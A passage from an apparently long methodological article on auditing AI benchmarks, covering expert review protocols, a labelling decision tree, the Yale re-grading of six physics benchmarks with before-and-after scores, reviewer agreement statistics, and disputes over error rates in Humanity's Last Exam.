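They tried the tool on two science benchmarks. One was ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped validate. The tool found 12 defects in it that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. The best single model found 10 of the 12, but this test is generous because it counts only defects the tool had uncovered.

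BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, gives a fairer one. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the issues exactly, and the best single model identified 13. The models cost under $15 in total, but they produced 383 findings, including duplicates, for experts to sort through. Depending on the model, 23% to 47% of the findings on the revised tasks exactly matched an expert's revision. Some of the rest were real defects that the experts had missed. In one task, all five models flagged that the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned.

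A second model can remove some of the false alarms. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 136 of 612 answer keys, and 125 of those flags remained after review by a second model instructed to defend the published key. This filter saves experts time but doesn't replace them, since both models may share a mistaken belief.

An audit that screens for suspicious questions should also review a random sample and report the two results separately, because the flagged questions alone can't show how common defects are. Even if 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions are flawed, the share in the whole benchmark could be small.

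### Who reviews

Reviewers should know the subfield, because many defects look harmless to anyone else. A Thai speaker working for Truong and colleagues found a question that asked how many nouns a passage contained. The correct count was seven, but the option read "three", probably because the scanning software had confused two similar Thai numerals. The team gave its medical questions to two licensed medical professionals. A specialist in magnetism will know that Pauli matrices and spin operators are both in common use, while another physicist might assume that the one they learned is standard.

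The question's author can explain what it was meant to ask, but is a poor choice as sole reviewer. Tu and colleagues blame many defects on the "curse of knowledge", in which people who write a task already know its hidden assumptions and don't notice that they are missing from the text.

How senior a reviewer needs to be depends on the material. A PhD student can check the rope-tension answer in a few minutes, so a professor isn't needed. Research-level problems need more senior reviewers, particularly if the reference answer is private and the reviewer has to derive one. Ansari and colleagues used PhD students for four benchmarks and, for CritPt, faculty members or researchers endorsed by a faculty supervisor. Reviewers of any rank need an easy way to skip questions outside their field.

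For a fixed number of reviews, assigning more reviewers to each case reduces mistakes but covers fewer answers. Suppose each reviewer has to decide only whether a rejection is a grader error, and gets this wrong 10% of the time. Two independent reviewers will both be wrong in 1% of cases and disagree in 18%. If a third reviewer settles the disagreements, also with a 10% error rate, the final error rate is 2.8%, with an average of 2.18 reviews per case.

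Reviewer errors matter most when one label is rare. If 5% of rejections are grader errors, single reviewers with a 10% error rate would report about 14%, because they would also mislabel 10% of the correct rejections as grader errors. Reviewing more answers wouldn't fix this. With two reviewers and a tie-breaker, the reported share would be about 7.5%. If the budget won't cover two reviewers for every case, using two on a random subset still helps show how reliable the labels are.

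### The order of work, and what to hide

A reviewer who sees all the material at once can easily be swayed by it. The review form can prevent this by showing the material in stages and saving the reviewer's judgment at each stage.

1. **The question alone.** The reviewer solves it or outlines a solution, and writes down any assumption it needs.
2. **The reference answer and worked solution.** The reviewer checks both and decides whether the question and the reference are sound.
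3. **The model's response.** The reviewer compares its final answer with the verified one and chooses a label.
4. **The grader's verdict and any AI-written review.** The reviewer may now change the label, and the form keeps both versions.

Experts read the question before the reference solution because seeing the solution first can make it harder to notice missing information in the question. Someone who has already seen the reference energy for the CritPt magnetism challenge can work out which operators its author used, and may not notice that the question doesn't specify them. Ansari and colleagues asked their CritPt reviewers to outline an approach before reading any reference solution.

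Outlining a solution takes less time than writing it in full and usually exposes a missing assumption, but it won't reveal an error in the last line. In the star question from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the reference solution had the right algebraic expression but got the final arithmetic wrong. For questions like that, the reviewer has to finish the calculation.

Hiding the model's name is the easiest form of blinding. Reviewers may be more lenient if they know an answer came from a leading model, or harsher if they distrust AI. *HandsOnAid* (2026), which used language models to judge first-aid advice, replaced the systems' names with random-looking codes. Whoever prepares the review form should also remove the model's name from the response itself.

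The grader's verdict is harder to hide. If every case in the audit is a rejection, the reviewers know the verdict in advance, and they may also guess that the auditor hopes to find grader errors. Mixing in accepted answers solves this and also lets the auditor check for false positives. *From Small to Large* similarly mixed 60 questions that every model had solved with the suspect ones, and hid from its model auditor which group each question came from and what the models had answered.

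Control answers with known labels, such as a correct formula in an unusual form or a plausible wrong one, are also useful. They need to be hard enough to reveal differences between graders. In *HandsOnAid*, all four judges scored all 45 control answers within the expected range, but each pair of judges agreed exactly on only 53% to 64% of real answers.

It is less clear whether reviewers should see an AI-written review. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 examine 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it called invalid were invalid, so an expert could save a lot of time by checking its reasons instead of reviewing each question from scratch. Ansari and colleagues gave their PhD students an AI-written preliminary review for the same purpose. But a fluent explanation can sway an expert, and if two reviewers read the same one, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Showing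 the AI review last keeps most of its value as a check on algebra and arithmetic, and makes it possible to record on the form how often it changed a reviewer's mind.

### A decision tree for the three labels

For a rejected answer, the reviewer's judgments lead to a label as follows:

```
1. Does the question determine the answer, apart from
   differences of form or permitted convention?
   ├── No  → benchmark error
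   └── Yes → 2. Is the reference answer correct?
             ├── No  → benchmark error
             └── Yes → 3. Is the model's answer equivalent to it,
                          in a form the question allows?
                       ├── No  → model error
                       └── Yes → grader error
```

For an accepted answer on a sound question, "no" at step 3 means a false positive, and "yes" means that the grader was right.

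In the polymer question, GPT-5.6-Sol's force has a minus sign and the reference doesn't. Either sign describes the same attraction, so the question passes step 1. The reference passes step 2, and the answers agree for small extensions at step 3, so the label is grader error. If the question had defined attraction as positive, the minus sign would have been a model error. A stricter reviewer might stop at step 2 and reject the reference as only an approximation. Recording the step that decided each label makes it easy to see where reviewers disagree.

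The CritPt magnetism challenge doesn't say whether it uses Pauli matrices or spin operators. The choice changes the energy by a factor of four, so it isn't a harmless convention. The question fails step 1, which makes the case a benchmark error whatever the model answered. Auditors can test for this problem by asking whether two competent specialists could follow the question correctly and still reach answers that disagree about the physics.

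The model's answer to the rope question, P/(3√6), is correct but unsimplified. It equals the reference answer, √6P/18, which is also correct, and the question asks for the tension without specifying its form, so the label is "grader error". If the question had asked for a rationalised denominator, the label would have been "model error".

Benchmark errors take precedence in this tree, as they did for Ansari and colleagues. A response that contains a real mistake therefore does not count as a model error if the question was also defective. A separate field on the form records mistakes in the response.

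### Repair or exclude

If a question fails step 1 or 2, the auditor has to repair or exclude it. Exclusion is quick and requires no new physics work, but it shrinks the benchmark and can change its mix of topics and difficulty, which by itself affects the score. Repair preserves the coverage but takes more expert work and judgment. Ansari and colleagues excluded defective questions from four benchmarks and repaired them where possible in the other two.

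What has to happen next depends on the defect:

| Defect | Repair | What to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | Correct it | Grade every model's existing answers again |
| Another answer is also correct | Add it to the answer key | Grade every model's existing answers again |
| An assumption or convention is missing | Add it to the question | Run every model again |
| No repair is defensible | Exclude the question | Remove it from every model's score |

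Existing answers are no use in the third case, because the models were answering a different question.

A good repair changes as little of the question as possible. For the magnetism challenge, the expert wrote out the energy formula in terms of Pauli matrices and changed nothing else. This settles the factor of four without helping with the calculation. In BIXBench, by contrast, an expert revised a question to require a decimal proportion instead of a percentage, although the judge already accepted both. An unnecessary requirement like this can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

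Whoever repairs the question should preferably not have seen the models' answers, since seeing them makes it tempting to choose the convention most models used. A second expert can then solve the repaired question without seeing the reference answer. If the two experts get different answers, the question still isn't ready.

Some questions aren't worth repairing. One in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance, speed or timing data, so repairing it would mean writing a new problem. Whether the auditor repairs or drops a question, they should publish the original wording, any new wording and the reason for the change, so that someone who disagrees can put the question back and recalculate the score.

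## The Yale re-grading of six physics benchmarks

Some physicists report that leading AI models are very capable when helping with their research, yet the same models have scored poorly on physics benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues carried out their audit to explain this mismatch. Most of them are physicists at Yale University, and the others include staff of Jump Trading, a trading firm that helped fund the work. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

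Three of the six benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw mainly on existing exercises and exams, so the models may have been trained on the problems and their solutions. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*), CMT-Benchmark (50 questions in condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids) and CritPt. Ansari and colleagues give more weight to these because a high score on them is less likely to come from memorized answers. They used only questions without images, each meant to have one definite final answer.

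### Which answers the physicists reviewed

The team ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics and scored its answers with each benchmark's own grader. The graders accepted at least one answer on 252 questions and rejected all of the model's answers on the other 250. To save expert time, the team sent only those 250 questions to reviewers.

HLE-Physics has 230 questions, and the team dropped the 28 that include images. PHYBench has public solutions for only 100 of its 500 problems, and its creators did not provide the rest when asked. The team drew 100 questions at random from 833 usable ones in PRISM-Physics, and another 100 from 5,520 in UGPhysics. They also replaced GPT-4o, the judge in the second stage of UGPhysics' grader, with a newer model.

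The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question and stopped at the first accepted answer. On the fifth HLE-Physics attempt, it could use tools such as code execution. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, it had one attempt. A PRISM-Physics question could therefore enter the audit because of one careless slip, while an HLE-Physics question entered only after five failed attempts.

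A physicist who knew the subfield gave each case one of the three labels, and the team removed every question with a benchmark error.

CritPt and CMT-Benchmark needed a different protocol because the team could not see which answers CritPt's grading service had rejected and did not have CMT-Benchmark's grading code. Reviewers therefore examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and a selection of 56 of the 71 challenges in CritPt, whatever the model had answered.

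Reviewers chose problems that matched their expertise, and each problem had one reviewer. Reviewers repaired what they could and supplied a verified solution. For CritPt, they derived the answers from scratch because the official references are private. The project team then checked the submitted forms.

This second protocol gives a better estimate of how many questions are defective, since it doesn't depend on the model failing them. The reviewers found defects in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges. They couldn't count grader errors, though, because there were no original verdicts to compare with.

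### What was wrong with the 250 rejections

| Benchmark | Attempts per question | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Up to 5 | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | Up to 5 | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 1 | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 1 | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

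The reviewers blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 rejections, or 4.8%. Benchmark errors account for 57.2% and grader errors for 38.0%.

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the two benchmarks with purely rule-based graders, produced 88 of the 95 grader errors. The other two, which use a language model as a judge either for every answer or as a second stage, produced the remaining seven.

These counts also give a rough estimate of each grader's recall, assuming that every accepted answer was correct and that the questions behind those answers were sound. The PRISM-Physics grader accepted 26 of 74 correct answers to sound questions (35%), and the UGPhysics grader accepted 78 of 81 (96%). On PHYBench, where the model had up to five attempts per question, it produced a correct answer to 84 sound questions, but the grader accepted a correct answer on only 44 of them. If some accepted answers were wrong,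 the true figures are lower.

One PHYBench question asks for the largest force between a rotating disk and a bug crawling on it. The reference answer is 5mω²R. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 5mRω², and the grading program gave it zero. Any algebra program treats reordered factors as equal, so the grader probably failed to parse the model's answer. If so, a single fix to the parsing step might remove many of the 40 grader errors.

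On HLE-Physics, by contrast, a better grader would have changed very little. Of the 98 rejections, 86 came from defective questions or references. A high count is not surprising, given how *Humanity's Last Exam* selected its questions. If the reviewers' labels are right, at least 43% of HLE-Physics questions (86 of 202) have such defects.

The 4.8% is a share of rejections, not the model's error rate. For HLE-Physics and PHYBench, it leaves out every question that the model got wrong at first and then right within five attempts. The corrected scores address how often a single attempt fails on a sound question.

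### The Kitaev model and other defective questions

Challenge 44 in CritPt concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet with a spin at every corner of a honeycomb lattice. Each spin has bonds to three neighbours. One bond couples the x-components of the two spins it joins, another the y-components, and the third the z-components. The challenge uses a lattice of 3 × 2 cells with opposite edges joined. Each cell contains two spins, for a total of 12.

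A solver must give the number of states that share the lowest energy, the number of those in the "flux-free sector" (a class of states distinguished in the physical model's solution), and the lowest energy to three decimal places. The challenge sets the strength of every bond to 1 but doesn't give the energy formula, so, as mentioned earlier, a solver has to guess whether to use Pauli matrices or spin operators.

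The choice of convention changes every energy by the same factor of four, so it doesn't affect how many states share the lowest energy. Two solvers who choose different conventions will therefore get the same two counts and disagree only on the energy. Outsiders can't tell which convention the official reference uses.

The reviewer added the formula

H = −Σ σᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σ σᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σ σᵢᶻσⱼᶻ,

where each sum runs over the bonds of one type. This also settles the sign, which the original left open.

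In other cases the question is clear but the reference is wrong. One PHYBench problem has two spacecraft moving at equal speeds through a flowing medium. Given their speeds v₁ and v₂ as seen from outside, and the angle between their paths, the task is to find the lowest possible speed of the medium. The reference is a long formula that simplifies to zero. But if the medium were at rest, each spacecraft's speed through it would equal its speed as seen from outside, so v₁ and v₂ would be equal. The model's answer is zero only when v₁ = v₂.

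A UGPhysics question asks whether a particle with less than critical damping can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than one with critical damping. The reference answer is no. Critical damping is commonly said to give the fastest return, but that is true only if the particle must not overshoot. A less damped particle can reach the equilibrium position sooner and then pass it. The question doesn't rule out overshooting, so the model's "yes" is correct.

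Sometimes both the reference answer and the model's first answer needed to change. A multiple-choice question in CMT-Benchmark asks which statements are true of a quantum magnet, but doesn't specify the number of dimensions or the measure of correlation. The reference answer was a and c, and GPT-5.6-Sol chose a and b. Once the reviewer had supplied the missing assumptions, the correct answer was a, b and c, which the model then gave.

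### Scores before and after

Ansari and colleagues calculated corrected scores by running the three models again on the remaining questions. They graded the answers on all six benchmarks with one judge, adapted from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The earlier scores for CritPt come from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by a company that tests and ranks AI models. The table gives mean@4 in per cent, except for the earlier CritPt scores, which are mean@5.

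| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.6 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
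| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol, but their scores are level once the grading errors are corrected. The original grader evidently rejected far more of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct answers than of Gemini's, presumably because of how GPT-5.6-Sol wrote them.

CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison. The team used the same judge both times and dropped only one question, so almost all of GPT-5.6-Sol's 26-point gain must come from the repairs. Afterwards, the model solved 48 of the 49 questions at least once in four attempts (a pass@4 of 98.0%), including at least 28 of the 29 repaired questions. This is good evidence that the defects, rather than the difficulty of the physics, caused most of the model's original failures on this benchmark.

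The last three rows, which cover the expert-written benchmarks, favour GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 because those models worked with tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. No model had tools on the first three benchmarks.

The team chose the judge from *Humanity's Last Exam* because only 4 of its 98 rejections (4.08%) were grader errors, the lowest share of any grader they audited. That percentage makes the judge look better than it is, because most of the 98 rejections were on defective questions, where a rejection could hardly count as a grader error. On sound questions, 4 of its 12 rejections were wrong. Its recall still seems high, since it recognised a correct answer on 104 of 108 questions.

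### What the model still got wrong

On the 116 retained HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's pass@4 was 91.4% and its mean@4 was 78.7%, which means it failed 99 of 464 attempts. Forty of those failures were on ten questions that it never answered correctly, and the other 59 were on questions that it answered correctly on another attempt. If the judge's verdicts are right, the model can be expected to get a sound question of this kind wrong about a fifth of the time when asked once.

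The physicists attributed five errors to the model on CritPt and two on CMT-Benchmark, the other two expert-written benchmarks. Challenge 18 in CritPt is an example. Two tiny glass-like particles each sit in a focused laser beam, and the light that one scatters pushes on the other. The task is to derive two constants, k₁ and k₂, which describe how strongly the particles' motions are coupled.

The coupling depends on each particle's polarizability α, which measures how strongly it responds to the light's electric field. α is generally complex, and its phase describes a lag between the field and the response. The reference answer for k₁ contains the real part of α₁α₂e^{ikd₀}, where d₀ is the distance between the particles and k is the light's wave number. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote α₁α₂ cos(kd₀), which is the same only if α₁α₂ is real. If α₁α₂ has phase δ, the correct factor is |α₁α₂| cos(kd₀ + δ).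 At a distance where cos(kd₀) is zero, the model's k₁ is zero even though the correct one generally is not.

All four attempts made this assumption. The question doesn't say that the particles absorb no light, and the general formula would have been right whether or not they absorb light. A defender of the model could still argue that physicists often treat such particles as non-absorbing, which makes α close to real.

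### Why are the two CritPt scores so far apart?

The repairs explain little of the rise on CritPt. Ansari and colleagues scored GPT-5.6-Sol at 82.6% on the 56 challenges before any repairs and at 87.5% on the 54 retained challenges afterwards. The main puzzle is why the official service scored it at 32.3% on the same unrepaired questions.

The choice of challenges can't explain the whole gap in scores. At 32.3% on 70 challenges with five attempts each, the official grader accepted 113 of 350 answers. Even if all 113 were on the 56 challenges that the Yale team chose, the official score on those would be 113/280, or 40.4%, which leaves at least 42 points of the gap unexplained.

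One explanation is that the official grader is too strict. It scores code, so a correct derivation can fail because of a programming slip, an unexpected form or a tight tolerance. An official reference may also depend on a convention that the question doesn't state, as could happen with the Kitaev model, in which case even a perfect grader would reject a reasonable answer. These faults could explain the whole difference only if official scoring rejected at least half of the model's correct answers. That is a high rate, but the PRISM-Physics grader apparently rejected about two-thirds of correct answers.

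The other explanation is that the Yale grading is too generous. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, CritPt challenges received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each, whereas a single Yale reviewer derived each replacement reference. If the official verdicts are right, at least half of the answers that the Yale grading accepted must be wrong.

Carelessness alone would not lead a reviewer to the same wrong answer as the model, because independent mistakes in a long calculation seldom produce the same formula. The two would have to share a mistake, which could happen if the reviewer worked with an AI tool, as the protocol allowed, or looked at the model's answer before finishing the derivation. They could also share a natural reading of the question that its author did not intend. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol got every sound challenge right every time, it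 must have matched the reviewers' references on at least 45 of its 84 attempts at the 21 defective challenges. A common default convention or a shared source would be an innocent explanation for those matches.

The judge could also have been lenient, although its instructions were strict. The prompt from *Humanity's Last Exam* requires it to reject an answer for "any inconsistency, ambiguity, non-equivalency". The prompt allows "a small margin of error" on numbers but does not specify the size, whereas Zhu and colleagues had physicists set the margin for each CritPt challenge.

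A difference in tools complicates both explanations. The company ran the original CritPt without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools such as code execution. The Yale team gave GPT-5.6-Sol those tools. They help with a problem like the Kitaev one, because a short program can find the lowest energy of 12 spins with 4,096 basis states. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the Yale runs, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. The repairs contributed to that rise, so it doesn't show the effect of the grading alone.

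Neither the CritPt team nor Artificial Analysis appears to have replied directly to the Yale paper, but both have since changed the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes CritPt v2, in which the benchmark's creators and other physicists corrected "underspecified statements, errors, and typos". The company adopted this version in October 2026. In November it added "grading robustness improvements" from the CritPt team and regraded every model, but did not say how many verdicts changed or in which direction.

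Early results on CritPt v2 suggest that the original scores were too low. When it launched, seven leading models each solved the same 30 of its 70 challenges on all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists for the original version is 35.7%, for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The models had code tools on CritPt v2, so not all of the difference comes from better questions. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 challenges in its overall index of model ability. In the same update, it replaced *Humanity's Last Exam* with a cleaned-up version of 1,000 questions.

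These changes make a strict grader and faulty official materials the more likely main cause, though they don't show that 82.6% is right. Two inexpensive tests on the original version would mostly settle the question. First, the Yale team could convert its stored answers into CritPt's code format and submit them to the official service, leaving the unreviewed challenges blank. If the service accepted about 80% of them, tools and answer format would explain most of the difference. If it accepted about 35%, the official and Yale materials would have to differ on which answers are correct.

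The second test is to submit the reviewers' own reference answers in the same way. The service would return the share it accepts, without revealing any official answer. For each rejected reference answer, the CritPt team and a second physicist could then confidentially compare the two derivations to see whether the fault lay in the code, the convention or the physics.

### Limits of the audit

Ansari and colleagues left the 252 accepted questions in the four audit runs unreviewed to reduce the reviewers' workload. The audit therefore can't measure false positives, and any defective questions that GPT-5.6-Sol happened to pass are still in the retained sets. The CritPt results suggest that there are some, since the model often matched the reviewers' answers to underspecified questions.

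The team removed defective questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them, which gives that model a small advantage over the other two. If Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a defective question that GPT-5.6-Sol got right, the question still counts against them. GPT-5.6-Sol leads on all six benchmarks after correction, but it beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.3 points on PHYBench and 1.2 points on UGPhysics, which is too little to mean much.

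The AI-written preliminary reviews in these four runs may also have swayed some reviewers towards a wrong label. The researchers respond that human experts made or verified every final label and took responsibility for it.

Such mistakes would matter most on HLE-Physics, because every wrong "benchmark error" label removes a question that the model failed. If 10 of the 86 labels were wrong and the model had failed those questions on every attempt, putting them back would lower its corrected mean@4 from 78.7% to 72.4%, still far above the original 47.3%.

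The researchers note that the question sets also differ before and after the audit. On HLE-Physics, this difference could account for the whole rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The judge accepted 382 of the model's 808 attempts before the audit. If all 382 were on the 116 retained questions, the model had already scored 82% on those questions, and the rise would depend almost entirely on whether the team was right to remove the other 86.

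The corrected scores contain rejections that nobody has audited. By the reviewers' account, GPT-5.6-Sol answered all 74 retained PRISM-Physics questions correctly on its single attempt in the audit run. In the later run, the new judge rejected all four of its answers to three of those questions. The judge also rejected all four of its answers to five UGPhysics questions, although the reviewers had found only one model error in that benchmark. The model's answers vary, so it may have answered some of these questions wrongly all four times by chance. The remaining rejections must come from false negatives by the new judge, wrong answers that the old grader had accepted, or wrong labels in the audit.

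The original PRISM-Physics grader accepted 26 of 100 answers in the audit run, but an average of only 13 per attempt in the run that produced the earlier published score. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. If the starting score were 26% instead of 13%, the rise would still be almost 70 points, but calculating the exact gain would require finding out why the two runs differ.

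## Checking the reviewers: agreement, adjudication and repeat audits

The Yale results depend on the accuracy of the reviewers' labels. A wrong "benchmark error" label removes a sound question from the retained set, and a wrong "grader error" label hides a mistake by the model. The usual first check is to have two people label the same cases and count how often they agree.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

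Raw agreement is the share of cases to which both reviewers give the same label. If reviewers A and B each examine the same 100 rejected answers and decide whether the model was at fault, their raw agreement is the number of matching decisions out of 100.

| | B: model at fault | B: model not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: model at fault | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| A: model not at fault | 4 | 56 | 60 |
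| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Reviewers A and B both blame the model in 34 of 100 cases and both clear it in 56, so their raw agreement is 90%. If A blamed the model in a random 40% of cases and B in a random 38%, both would blame it in 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2% of cases and both would clear it in 0.60 × 0.62 = 37.2%, so they would agree in 52.4% of cases by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement Pₒ and chance agreement Pₑ,

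κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Here κ = (0.900 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524) = 0.79, so the reviewers achieved 79% of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa can be much lower when one label is rare. Suppose both reviewers blame the model in only 3 cases, both clear it in 87, and they disagree on the same 10 as before. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is now 85.3% and kappa is 0.32. The drop reflects a real weakness, because both reviewers blamed the model in only 3 of the 13 cases where at least one did. They mostly disagree about which answers are model errors, even though they agree that such errors are rare. An audit should therefore report both raw agreement and kappa, and preferably the whole table.

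### How far the Yale reviewers agreed

Two physics PhD students labelled each of 196 of the 250 rejected answers. They chose the same label in 140 cases (71%) and different labels in 56, and a third reviewer settled all 56. Ansari and colleagues divide the disagreements by the pair of labels involved:

- benchmark error or grader error: 34
- benchmark error or model error: 19
- grader error or model error: 3

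How much these disagreements matter depends on what the reader wants to know. In the first 34 cases, neither reviewer counted the answer against the model. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault only in the other 22, so they agreed on this question in 174 of 196 cases, or 89%. They disagreed about whether the grader was at fault in 37 cases (34 + 3), which gives 81% agreement. Agreement was lowest, at 73%, on whether the benchmark was at fault.

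| Benchmark | Reviewed twice | Same label | Agreed on whether the model was at fault | Agreed on whether the grader was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 84 | 71% | 85% | 87% |
| PHYBench | 47 | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| PRISM-Physics | 51 | 63% | 96% | 65% |
| UGPhysics | 14 | 79% | 93% | 86% |
| All four | 196 | 71% | 89% | 81% |

PRISM-Physics has the lowest reviewer agreement on labels but the highest on whether the model was at fault. The reviewers almost always found GPT-5.6-Sol not at fault, but in 17 cases one blamed the question or reference and the other blamed the grader. The grader's recall, estimated earlier at 35%, could be as low as 29% if all 17 were grader errors, or as high as 46% if all 17 were benchmark errors.

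The paper doesn't report kappa or divide the 140 matching labels by type, but its other counts limit what kappa could be. The final results contain only 12 model errors, so if the team kept every label on which two reviewers agreed, the reviewers agreed on a model error at most 12 times. Kappa for whether the model was at fault would then be at most about 0.46 and could be close to zero. The same method gives a kappa of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for whether the grader was at fault.

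So the question with the higher raw agreement has the lower kappa, as in the second invented example. The Yale labels are good evidence that few of the rejections were model errors, but much weaker evidence about which ones were.

### What the third review settled

At least 10 of the 22 disagreements about the model must have ended in its favour, since the final count has only 12 model errors. Even if the third reviewers were too lenient and should have decided all 22 against the model, there would be at most 34 model errors out of 250, or 13.6% instead of 4.8%. The graders and benchmarks would still be responsible for most of the rejections.

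The third reviews matter more for the corrected score on HLE-Physics. On 13 of its questions, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. In the worst case, where all 13 were wrongly removed and the model would fail them every time, its corrected mean@4 should be about 71% instead of 78.7%.

Nobody checked the labels on the 54 cases with a single review, 23 of which are from PRISM-Physics. If reviewers disagreed on these cases as often as they did on the rest of each benchmark, a second review would produce about 16 conflicts, including about five over whether the model was at fault. Although five is only 2% of the 250 rejections, it is large relative to the 12 model errors.

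Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If each reviewer independently misjudged whether the model was at fault 6% of the time, they would disagree in about 11% of cases, as the Yale reviewers did. On average, both would be wrong in fewer than one of 196 cases. But the Yale reviewers' mistakes may not have been independent, since both had read the same AI-written review.

### Checks that agreement can't replace

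Agreement measures reviewers' consistency, but an auditor can also measure their accuracy by planting control cases with known labels among the real ones. These can include questions from which the auditor has deleted a necessary convention. Contributors to the Yale system were each asked for 30 reviews. Adding three planted cases to every batch of 30 would have added about 45 to the 446 reviews of the first two rounds. If the reviewers had labelled all 45 correctly, their average error rate on such cases would probably be below 7%, by the rule of three.

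The auditor can also use planted cases to test how much the AI-written review influences reviewers. The auditor attaches a deliberately wrong review to some of these cases and counts how often reviewers follow it.

A second review is most useful if the second reviewer can't see the first one's label. A third reviewer should likewise choose a label before seeing the other two reviewers' labels or reasons. Mixing in some cases on which the first two agreed with the disputed ones also helps. If a third reviewer who hadn't seen the AI review checked a random 60 of the 140 agreed cases and upheld every label, shared mistakes would probably affect fewer than 5% of the agreed cases.

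Having two reviewers derive a reference answer independently is a stronger check than comparing their labels. They can easily agree by luck when choosing among three labels, but not when deriving a long formula. Independent derivation also takes the most work of any check, so it makes sense to start with references that the first reviewer changed in the model's favour.

Publishing every label lets outsiders do some of this checking. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a checked version of the *Humanity's Last Exam* benchmark, is a good example. It publishes separate verdicts on each question's problem, final answer and worked solution, with notes on any changes. If a question is still in doubt, the entry gives the reason and the kind of specialist who could settle it.

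### Why audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* disagree

Several audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* have found widely different error rates in it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, estimated that published evidence directly conflicted with 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions (95% interval about 25% to 33%). It combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

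FutureHouse blamed how the benchmark's creators collected and reviewed questions. Contributors had to write questions that leading models failed, while reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues had one to three experts review each question, but several quick reviews can all miss an error that shows up only when someone works through the problem.

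Some of the disputed answers are open to argument. The reference answer for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only a few atoms of it, that it may be a solid, and that published figures for noble gases on Earth leave it out. The question's author could reply that oganesson belongs to the noble-gas group and was certainly rare. According to another reference answer, adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this but accepted that someone might have seen it once, so the answer is a poor reference but not necessarily false.

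The benchmark's team responded with its own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. Phan and colleagues estimated the rate of expert disagreement with the answers at about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method.

To see how much this rule matters, suppose three experts review each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound questions and notices 60% of defects.

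| Rule for flagging a question | Sound questions flagged | Defective questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one expert objects | 14% | 94% |
| At least two object | 0.7% | 65% |

Many of the questions flagged under the first rule are sound, and the second rule misses a third of the defects. The true error rate in the team's subset could therefore be above or below 18%, and the drop from 25% to 18% doesn't prove that the extra objections were mistaken.

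Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted each one up to eight times. Internal experts then decided whether to approve the question. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. The process verified 641 questions without changes, revised 1,170 and left 689 uncertain.

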